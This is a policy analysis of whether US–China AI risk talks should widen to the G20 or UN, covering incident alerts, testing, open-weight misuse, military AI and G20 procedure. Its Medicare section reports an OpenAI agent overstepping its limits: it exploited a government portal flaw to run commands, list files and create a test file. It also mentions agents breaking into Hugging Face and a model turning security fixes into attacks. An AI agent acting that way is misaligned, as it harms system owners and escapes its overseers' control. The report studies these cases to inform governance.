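# Widening AI governance talks from two states to the G20 or the United Nations

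## The US–China AI talks and what it would mean to widen them

In 2026 the governments of the United States and China opened an official dialogue on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after President Donald Trump's preferred term for the technology, and Beijing calls it an AI dialogue. Only the two governments take part. Other governments, companies and scholars disagree about whether to widen the talks by bringing in more states, and if so, where and when. The obvious places are the G20, a group of large economies, and the United Nations (UN). Any advice on widening has to start from what Washington and Beijing have agreed, which is less than the headlines of September and November 2026 suggest.

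### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials first met formally on AI in Geneva in May 2024, during Joe Biden's presidency. They agreed that AI brings both risks and opportunities and needs global governance, but they agreed on nothing more concrete. The newsletter Geopolitechs called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but still considered it a success, given how tense relations were. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, particularly by China, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. The two delegations also consisted of different kinds of officials. Both sides said they wanted to continue, but the Geneva dialogue did not go beyond one meeting.

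The firmest US–China statement on AI of the Biden years came in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording. The official Chinese summary made the same point. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* noted that it was unclear whether talks or action would follow, and that the Geneva meeting had probably not covered the subject.

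Trump and Xi agreed to open talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, and their governments have discussed it alongside trade ever since. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists better communication on AI risks among the results of that summit and the next one, along with new trade and investment bodies, a $30 billion tariff-reduction framework and a longer trade truce. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead on both AI and trade.

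The United States and China held their first AI exchange on Sunday 20 September 2026, during an eighth round of trade consultations in the United States. China's commerce ministry counted it as the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism, according to *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026), a report in the Chinese business daily 每日经济新闻. Bessent spoke more modestly of "setting up a mechanism". This difference led to some confusion in later coverage. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* follows the US administration in calling the November talks inaugural, but by the commerce ministry's count they would be the second.

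Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the day of the main meeting, Trump posted that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. A few hours later, Xi asked at the White House for AI to stay under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges 'human control' over AI* (2026). The two presidents nonetheless approved a standing dialogue and an incident channel, a direct line for either government to warn the other of a serious AI incident. Beijing's brief account, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), reported an exchange of views on risks and benefits, another round in November, and the incident channel. Analysts cited in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no major breakthrough but valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

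The third summit of the year took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the leaders' meeting of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), and lasted about an hour. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. The summit's results on AI were announced only in spoken remarks. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC on 20 November that both sides had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The same day, Trump told reporters that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". He did not say what the guardrails would contain. As KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out, no one has announced when the two governments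 would negotiate them or how they would apply.

The military understanding is the more specific of these results, but it rests on Bessent's account. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* did not find it in any written statement from the talks. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) gives the Chinese version of what Xi told Trump, taken from Xinhua, which is about preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control in general. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, raises the practical question of whether a person could approve an operation as a whole or a commander would have to confirm each strike. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons was much narrower, but both governments put it in writing.

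It is unconfirmed whether the two governments held the AI exchange they had promised for November. Bessent said in September that senior officials would meet on AI again in Shenzhen in about two months, as 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reported from Hong Kong, so the exchange may have taken place at the summit itself. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* instead reports that the two sides set a separate session for 27 November and were preparing for it within the trade mechanism, but it names no source for the date. No official account has confirmed whether that session took place, so an adviser can't assume it was either held or cancelled. The next fixed date is the G20 leaders' summit in Miami on 14–15 December 2026, where Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026).

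### What the dialogue covers and what is not public

Washington has said more about the agenda than Beijing has. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent, in a speech on 10 November, said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command. In September he had also mentioned protocols for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that escape control, and for cyber and biological weapons capabilities that might spread to non-state groups. Beijing's public summary refers to risks and benefits without giving any of this detail.

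Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a commentary account with ties to China's state broadcaster, published a fuller but unofficial Chinese list, citing people close to the Chinese negotiators. Its article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, called for the November talks to settle which situations count as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. It also called for rules on which incidents a government must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if it does not.

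Bessent has said that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements on who would staff the incident channel, what would trigger an alert, or what either side should do after one. If an American company's agents broke out of a test and got into computers in China, the company would have to notice and tell Washington. Someone in Washington would have to judge the event serious enough to report, and someone in Beijing would have to receive the message, believe it and decide what to do.

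These omissions matter because part of the danger is that one government will misread the other. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that an intrusion by stray agents was not a deliberate attack. He still thinks a hotline would be a step in the right direction. In the same report, the investor Stephen Wu wonders whether the text defines an incident, and whether a stolen model or a market crash would count. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, thinks modest exchanges of technical information are the likely start and an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

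A recent case also shows the limits of an incident channel between two countries. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government health-statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. It reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident channel, as Bessent describes it, would carry a warning about such an event from Washington to Beijing, but not to Canberra.

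### Four forms of widening

People who call for wider talks can mean different things, and how much the United States and China would have to give up depends on which they mean.

The least demanding way to widen the talks is to inform other states. The two governments keep the talks bilateral and pass on what others need to know. In the Australian case, Washington would send Canberra the same warning it sent Beijing, which would give Australia useful information but no say in the talks.

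The United States and China can also ask other states to endorse a text. Trump and Xi might ask the other G20 leaders in Miami to adopt their understanding on human involvement in military operations in a declaration. Other governments could press for changes, but they would be starting from a draft they did not write.

Admitting other states to the talks goes further. Britain, for instance, has its own government institute for testing AI models and could join the exchange on pre-release testing. It would then hear what the Americans and the Chinese tell each other and could raise its own subjects, so the two could no longer set the agenda alone. They might also say less with a third party present.

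Lastly, the United States and China can hand a matter to an institution. A UN body might collect incident reports from every state and circulate them, roughly as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear accidents. Such a body would need a mandate, money and permanent staff, and this option leaves the two states with the least control over who learns what.

The two governments could use different formats for different parts of the dialogue. For example, they could inform other states about incidents but keep their exchange on testing methods closed.

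### The G20 and the United Nations

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It includes the United States, China, India, Russia, Brazil, Japan and the largest European economies, but leaves out smaller states with a considerable stake in AI, such as Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Members decide by consensus, so a single determined member can block a text. The group has no permanent secretariat, so much depends on the holder of the one-year presidency, who sets the agenda and issues the invitations. The United States holds the presidency in 2026. The commitments that leaders adopt are political and not legally binding.

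Each of the UN's 193 member states has one vote in the General Assembly, whose resolutions on a subject like AI are recommendations. The 15-member Security Council can bind every member state, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. States can also negotiate a treaty under UN auspices, which binds only those that join it. The UN therefore cannot impose rules on the United States or China against its will. The UN has two new bodies on AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all member states, first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports on the evidence and does not make rules.

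### Where the two governments stand

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence, according to VOA. He also called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that need watching. Within days he promised joint guardrails, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report in which he said that both leaders want regulations. These statements are consistent if he objects to rules from a global body but not to a bargain with Xi, as the phrase "the two of us" suggests. That reading may be too tidy, since in September he wanted no change at all. American reserve about the UN predates this administration. At Geneva in 2024, Biden's delegation gave no direct answer on whether it supported negotiating AI rules in the UN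 framework, and it seemed reluctant even to use words such as "rules" or "standards".

China's stated position has moved less. At Geneva it wanted the UN to be the main channel and global standards to rest on broad consensus rather than on the preferences of the United States and its allies. On 28 September 2026, the Monday after the Washington summit, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and in the same answer asked for a central UN role in a fairer system of governance. Chinese experts usually defend this preference by citing the UN's universal membership and the voice it gives developing countries. The preference also reflects China's interests. Key4biz's *Trump, Xi e Putin a Shenzhen*, an Italian analysis, describes Beijing as seeking both more access to advanced technology and more influence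 over how the world governs it.

Guo did not explain how the pathway would lead from the two-state talks to the UN. The Yuyuan Tantian commentary does call for more countries' voices to be heard, which would be the nearest thing to a Chinese request for widening on the November agenda. But it does so while discussing a broader US–China exchange, and the phrase "multilateral framework" comes from the summary on the website that republished the commentary. This is weak evidence that China plans to open the talks to other countries.

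Across the four forms, the two positions are less opposed than they appear. Trump ruled out handing AI to an international regulator, but his statement leaves room for warning Australia about a runaway agent, and a non-binding sentence in a G20 declaration is hard to call regulation. Guo favoured the UN, but he offered no other state a seat in China's talks with Washington.

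## Which subjects need more than two governments

Whether the talks need more members depends on their subject, and "AI" is too broad to send to any forum. Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue*, written after Biden and Xi first agreed to AI talks in November 2023, pointed out that the word can cover anything from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons and ChatGPT. It advised officials to pick specific problems and leave the intractable ones aside, and the same advice applies to widening the talks. Most of what the two governments have discussed, or others have urged them to take up, falls under five subjects: incident alerts, an exchange of testing methods, misuse by non-state actors, human control of military AI, and limits on the pace of development.

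Four questions help to sort them.

- Who can cause the harm? If only American and Chinese companies can, two governments can prevent much of it.
- Who suffers it? States that bear the harm need at least a warning.
- Who controls the inputs, meaning the chips, data centres and models? An agreement that depends on a factory in a third state will not hold without that state's help.
- What secrets would governments have to share? The more sensitive they are, the stronger the case for a small group.

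When the answers conflict, as they often do, splitting the subject is usually better than looking for one forum that suits all of it.

| Subject | Who can cause the harm | Who suffers it | Who controls the inputs | Secrets to share | Governments needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Mostly American and Chinese developers, for now | Any state with computers online | The developer, who holds the logs | Few, if the warning omits technical detail | All, as recipients |
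| Testing methods | Frontier developers | Anyone | Developers and government testing institutes | Many, including test questions and model weaknesses | Two, or a small group with testing institutes |
| Misuse by non-state actors | Anyone with a capable model | Anyone | The developer until it publishes a model, then nobody | Few for release rules, many for police work | Two to begin with on releases, all on policing |
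| Human control of military AI | Any armed force that uses AI | Parties to a war and their neighbours | Each state's own forces | Few for a principle, many for checking it | Two for nuclear crises, many for the principle |
| Limits on pace | A few companies, mostly in two states | Everyone | Chipmakers, their suppliers and data-centre hosts in several states | Very many, including the size of training runs | Two to begin, the supplier states to make it last |

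### Incident alerts and the Medicare case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. This happened at about 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia. It was still 18 June in the United States, the date Prime Minister Anthony Albanese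 gives in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Its staff confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. The news had taken 92 days to reach the top of the Australian government. OpenAI took up to 54 of those days to identify the incident and at least 29 more to tell Australia. Albanese complained about the company's delay but also wanted to know why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*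 (2026).

If the incident channel had existed in June, it would have carried nothing until August, because OpenAI had not yet found the breach. OpenAI could then have chosen whether to tell Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says both governments would first need domestic systems that require companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for telling each other. OpenAI and Anthropic, another American frontier developer, told Australia's parliament in October that they decide for themselves whether to report such cases. Both would welcome a legal duty to report, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

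The Medicare breach might also have fallen below the threshold. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent's unauthorised access to websites in the United States or China. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Albanese described the breach as minor.

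If Washington had warned Beijing anyway, Australia could have been worse off. The flaw was still there in September, so a foreign government that received a detailed alert in August would have known how to get into an Australian server before Australia knew of the problem. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, says AI has cut the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it from about two and a half years to about ten hours.

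The channel could still have helped indirectly. If setting it up had led Washington to demand reports from American companies, US officials might have known by mid-August and could have phoned Canberra, a close ally. But Australia would have benefited from the domestic reporting rule, not from the line to Beijing.

Australia didn't need the G20 or the UN in this case either. One call from OpenAI to the right office would have saved about a month. Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, a week before the company formally notified the government. Australia is now writing its own rules. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including mandatory reporting within a fixed time, and plans to put an AI bill to parliament in 2027. This approach can work for a country whose market the companies want to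 keep. It will do much less for a small state that has no AI law and no close ally in Washington. Nobody can tell in advance whose server a stray agent will enter next, which is the best argument for a wider alert system.

### Why alerts suit a shared hub

Governments could extend alerts to more states by adding direct lines, but the number of lines grows quickly. Connecting every pair among n governments takes n(n−1)/2 lines, which is one line for two states, 210 for the 21 members of the G20, and 18,528 for the 193 members of the UN. If each member connected to a shared hub instead, the whole UN would need only 193 lines.

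These figures overstate the advantage somewhat, since most alerts would come from the few countries where frontier developers work. If only the United States and China sent warnings, they would need one line between them and 191 each to everyone else, or 383 in all. Two large foreign ministries could manage that many. Setting up each line would be harder, because it needs an agreed threshold, a standard form and a contact who reads the message the same day. The email to Services Australia shows what happens without such a contact. A hub could settle these things once for all its members and pass warnings between governments that barely speak to each other.

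If a hub served only the G20, the EU and the African Union would still have to forward each warning to their 27 and 55 member states, respectively.

The hub could tell a government that an agent had entered one of its systems and whom to call, while the developer sent the technical details straight to the victim, so the hub would not need to receive them. Some alerts should bypass the hub altogether. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. A direct line between the two governments would suit that purpose better than a notice to all 193 UN members.

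### Testing methods

The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) reports that Bessent and He planned to discuss standards for testing advanced models at talks in Shenzhen, and that their earlier talks had produced few tangible results. Wide membership seems justified because bad testing can hurt people anywhere, but it would also make the tests and their results harder to keep secret. A test loses much of its value once developers can train their models on the questions. A test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may contain dangerous knowledge, and test results reveal where an unreleased model is weak.

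Still, some of the best expertise lies outside the two countries. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* describes a test in which a model must complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. American and Chinese officials could learn from the people who built the test. For a state with no testing institute, published methods and results would probably be more useful than a place in the talks.

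Some testing needs no agreement between governments, because anyone can download and test an open-weight model. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, and the British institute have both evaluated GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Exchanging information matters more for closed models and models still in training. Poe Zhao, an analyst interviewed in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, says Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but current rules give no independent evaluator continuing access to a laboratory during development. US law does not require such access either, though Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed it. The US and Chinese governments may therefore have less to tell each other about unreleased models than the agenda implies.

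### Misuse by non-state actors

After the Beijing summit in May, Bessent said the two governments would set up a protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted in TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. For a closed model, this mainly means preventing theft and controlling who uses it, and the developer's home government can do much of that. But once a company has published the weights of an open-weight model, according to the AISI analysis, users can remove the safeguards and run copies on private systems, and nobody can withdraw the model.

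It therefore matters a great deal how long the most advanced capabilities stay with a few companies. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Epoch combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the highest-scoring open-weight model available and found the latest earlier date when the leading model at that time was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them on many random resamples of the benchmark results. It treated the open-weight model as having caught up if it beat that leading model in at least 5% of the resamples.

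That rule is generous. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be wider, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

Cyber capability is the more relevant measure for misuse, and estimates of the lag in it are similar. AISI found that two Chinese open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 it had measured a gap of six to ten months. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 in the lead. The same page lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update. CAISI judged GLM-5.2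 still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. But no estimate here exceeds a year for current models, and governments often need longer to negotiate a text.

Not every government necessarily has to help write the rules on releases. The leading open-weight models in these comparisons all come from Chinese companies, so an agreement to test models for dangerous capabilities before publishing them would depend first on Beijing. Washington also has a gap to close, because its voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models does not cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

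However, a two-state rule would weaken as developers elsewhere improved. Mistral in France and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates have both published open-weight models. Epoch gives Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, from April 2024, a score of 121, against 152 for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026. Mixtral's score is a poor guide to what Mistral can build today because the model is two years old. But if American and Chinese companies held back their most capable open-weight models, users would turn to developers that still released theirs, so France and the Emirates would need to join fairly early.

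Governments also disagree about whether openness is the problem. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July. The Straits Times reported that Bessent told CNBC America's technological lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. An official who believes that will put more effort into staying ahead than into agreeing on a shared rule for releasing models.

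Policing is the subject that needs every government. A criminal group can run a downloaded model from any country with a few rented servers, and only the local authorities can arrest its members. Those authorities will rarely want to share intelligence on such groups with 192 other governments, so the states concerned will do most of this work through ordinary police cooperation.

### Human control of military AI

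Any armed force can misuse AI, and many will be able to afford the technology, since a small autonomous drone does not need the most advanced chips. Far fewer states could cause the worst outcomes. Nine have nuclear weapons. But a US–China war would harm Japan, Taiwan and many others that had no say in how either side used its AI systems.

The United States and China can usefully discuss military AI in detail with each other. Brookings recommended common expectations about how rigorously armed forces test AI systems before fielding them, with human control of nuclear launches as an early success. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), written at the American nuclear laboratory Sandia, likewise proposed a separate bilateral dialogue on military uses. Such talks would include how commanders receive and approve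 recommendations from a machine, which neither side would want to discuss in front of a large audience.

Many states can sign a statement of principle because it requires them to disclose almost nothing. Camp and Bachman note that 55 states had endorsed a US-led declaration on responsible military use of AI. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a person really decided on a strike or just pressed a button when the software prompted them, and proving it would require states to open up their military systems. More signatures would spread the principle of human control without making compliance easier to check.

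### Limits on pace and the chip supply chain

The agenda Bessent has described does not include a joint limit on how fast companies develop more capable models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. That gives each side a reason to refuse a limit. If they wanted one, the two governments could begin alone, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese. They would have to tell each other how much computing power their companies use and for what, which is among the most closely guarded information in the industry.

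Making the limit last would take more than two governments, because the hardware comes from several places. Some of the most important of these places are poorly represented in the G20 or the United Nations.

| Place | Part in the supply chain | In the G20? | In the UN? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Makes most of the world's most advanced chips | No | No |
| Netherlands | Makes the machines that print their finest patterns | Only through the EU | Yes |
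| South Korea | Makes much of the specialised memory | Yes | Yes |
| Japan | Supplies chipmaking materials and equipment | Yes | Yes |
| United Arab Emirates | Hosts large data centres | No | Yes |

Taiwan is the hardest case because its largest chipmaker, TSMC, makes the processors that most frontier developers train on, but Beijing regards the island as part of China and would not accept it as a member of either forum. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make those chips. The Netherlands has its own seat at the UN, but in the G20 it is represented only through the EU unless the presidency invites it as a guest.

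Washington already reaches much of this supply chain by other means. Its November limits on China's access to chips extend to data centres in third countries, and it adopted them without asking the G20 or the UN. It also leads Pax Silica, a coalition on AI supply chains. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026) lists the ten states that signed the coalition's declaration on 15 November. Four of them (Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates) are outside the G20. Taiwan and the Netherlands did not sign.

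A group of supplier states would suit a limit on the pace of AI development better than the G20 or the UN. But the members of Pax Silica, one such group, want to keep sensitive technology away from "hostile actors", and China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings" the day after they signed. Beijing is unlikely to trust that coalition to enforce a limit on both China and the United States. Brookings also advised leaving chip controls out of the talks, and in May the Tsinghua University scholar Sun Chenghao suggested to the news agency AFP that separate meetings on chip exports might improve the atmosphere. The two governments can follow that advice on alerts or testing, but not if they want to limit the pace of development, because computing power is the most practical thing to limit.

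## Using the G20

The G20 is most useful for widening the talks by asking other states to endorse a text. Its members can agree on a political commitment within a year. But the group has no staff to run an alert hub or compare test results, so its members have to hand practical work to another organisation. In addition, a government that opposes international AI regulation holds the presidency for 2026.

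### How a subject becomes a G20 commitment

Each G20 presidency chooses its priorities and then decides which working groups will meet. NE Global's *Washington takes the reins of the G20 for 2026* reports that the US State Department named three priorities for the year: fewer regulatory burdens, affordable and secure energy, and new technologies. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the United States runs only four working groups, compared with Brazil's 22 in 2024. They cover growth and deregulation, energy, innovation, and trade. AI belongs to the innovation group. Military AI fits none of the four, so a government that wanted the G20 to discuss it would have to go through the foreign ministers or the leaders' negotiators.

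Those negotiators, called sherpas, draft the declaration that leaders issue at the summit. They first met under the US presidency in December 2025 and held their second drafting session in Washington at the end of June. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites two anonymous delegation members who said the Americans at that session wanted to remove poverty reduction, the energy transition and gender from the text, and to concentrate on immigration, crime, terrorism, foreign investment and "fair trade". AI was not among the priorities they listed.

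Meanwhile the working groups negotiate more detailed texts, and ministers meet to settle the points their officials could not agree on. The sherpas then decide whether to copy a ministerial text into the leaders' declaration, attach it, welcome it in a sentence or leave it out.

Finally, ministers or leaders ask other organisations to do the follow-up work. The finance ministers who met in Asheville, North Carolina, on 31 August and 1 September 2026 were expecting several papers from such organisations, including two listed in the chair's statement that the US Treasury published for the G20 (2026). The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, was due to give them an interim report on tax and business. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators, was finishing a paper on responsible adoption of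 AI.

Suppose Washington and Beijing wanted every G20 government to use a standard form for AI incident warnings. The presidency would put the form to the innovation group, whose officials would debate what counts as an incident. Ministers would then adopt it, and leaders would welcome it in their declaration. The OECD, which already collects reports of AI incidents, might maintain the form, but China is not an OECD member and might want another organisation to do so. Even without delays, the process would take most of a year, and no government would be legally required to use the form.

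### Consensus without a secretariat

A joint statement needs unanimous support in principle, according to Jiji Press' *G20 Finance Heads Urge End to Imbalance-Fueling Nonmarket Policies* (2026). If one member objects, the host can reword the passage, drop it, or issue a chair's statement instead. In Asheville, the United States issued a chair's statement that kept all 17 paragraphs, with a footnote recording that every member present had agreed except China, which objected to four of the paragraphs.

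The four paragraphs covered supply chains and shipping routes, trade imbalances, and the debts of poor countries. *Promising Progress from the G20 Finance Ministerial Meeting at Asheville* (Kirton, 2026) suggests that China's delegates may have been saving concessions for Xi's meeting with Trump later that month, or that the Americans insisted on their own wording. A Chinese spokesperson regretted the outcome and said the G20 should work by consensus and equal participation, according to Sinocism's *Why China Regrets That This G20 Meeting Failed to Issue a Communiqué*.

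China did not object to the statement's passages on AI, which welcome investment in the technology, mention risks to the financial sector, and support work against fraudsters who use AI. These passages were not controversial, but they show that the two governments can agree on AI in the G20 while they disagree about trade in the same document.

Chair's statements are common. The finance ministers also ended their October 2025 meeting with one under South Africa's presidency, as Shalal, Gumbi and Parakozov report in *G20 issues Chair Summary highlighting global economic resilience amid risks*. How much the lack of consensus matters for an AI safety text depends on who objects. If the United States and China both accepted a sentence on warning other states about runaway agents and only Russia refused, a footnote recording its objection would do little harm. If China refused, the statement would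 be little more than an American document.

The G20 has no secretariat, so each presidency supplies its own staff and largely starts again. As a result, the group's interest in AI has changed with the host. In 2024, under Brazil, the digital ministers of the G20 (2024) discussed AI for sustainable development and for reducing inequality. In 2025, South Africa set up a task force on AI, data governance and innovation. The United States, as host, wants AI to raise productivity. There is no permanent office to remind members of what they promised under the previous host, and nobody would be on duty to take an incident warning at night.

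### From Osaka to Johannesburg

The G20's main achievement on AI safety is the G20 AI Principles, a non-binding text from 2019. The principles are drawn from a set that the OECD adopted in May of that year. Japan, which held the G20 presidency, took them to a meeting of trade and digital ministers in Tsukuba in June, and the leaders welcomed them in Osaka at the end of the month. The ministers supported the first part of the text, which contains five principles for trustworthy AI: inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety and security, and accountability. They only "took note" of the second part, which recommends national policies such as investment in research.

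The safety principle is fairly demanding, but it specifies no test, authority or deadline. According to the principle, AI systems should work properly throughout their life, including under foreseeable misuse, and should not pose unreasonable safety risks. Developers should also be able to trace how a system reached a result and should manage risks continuously.

Osaka is still a useful precedent for widening the talks. China, India, Russia and Indonesia were outside the OECD, but through the G20 they accepted the core of an OECD text within about five weeks. This was possible because the text was already drafted and required little of them. In May 2024 the OECD updated its principles, adding that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The update did not automatically carry over to the G20 version, which still has the 2019 text.

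The Johannesburg declaration of 22 November 2025 is a weaker basis for safety talks because the United States boycotted the summit. PTI's *Solidarity, equality and sustainability key pillars of inclusive growth, says G20 Declaration* reports that the attending leaders adopted it by consensus. However, Argentina's representative said his government could not endorse it. On AI, the leaders repeated earlier language about safe and trustworthy systems and gave most of their attention to development, including a plan to help African countries with computing power, data and skills. China supported the declaration. But a G20 text on frontier AI can't do much for safety without the country where most of the leading developers work, and the current US administration has no reason to feel bound by it.

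### The Carolina Principles and the US draft

On 2 September 2026, in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, American and Chinese ministers next agreed on a G20 text that bears on AI, a day after the finance ministers had failed to reach consensus in the same state. Eastland reports in *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said every G20 nation had endorsed the text. The Mexican newspaper El Universal names China and Russia among the countries whose ministers signed the accompanying declaration.

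Before the meeting, the Trump administration announced a more ambitious aim. *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that a White House official said Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. Mint's *AI rules vs innovation* carried the same account from Reuters. After the meeting, Eastland wrote that the principles call on G20 nations to avoid creating new AI regulatory bodies.

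The final text, *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), contains no such clause and does not mention AI, only "emerging technologies". In the closest passages, the G20 advises governments to apply existing sector rules "where appropriate" and to "focus any new regulation on novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address". Under that wording, a government could create an AI safety agency and reasonably argue that runaway agents are a novel consideration.

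Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who co-hosted the meeting, described the principles more strongly than the text supports. The Straits Times' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G-20 tech meeting* reports that he told delegates the signatories had agreed to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI. He did not give reporters a copy of the text that day. Nobody has published the US draft, so it is unclear whether other governments removed a ban on new regulators during the negotiations. The White House may have asked for the ban only in conversation, or dropped it before the ministers arrived.

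The principles cover risk only briefly. Under them, governments should maintain "appropriate risk management" when they exempt experiments from normal rules, and technical standards should reflect "a balance of risk considerations and opportunities". When governments evaluate regulation, they should also consider the downsides of adopting a technology late or not at all. The word "safety" does not appear in the principles, and it appears only once in the longer ministerial statement of the G20 (2026), in a passage on using AI to compare product test data between trading partners.

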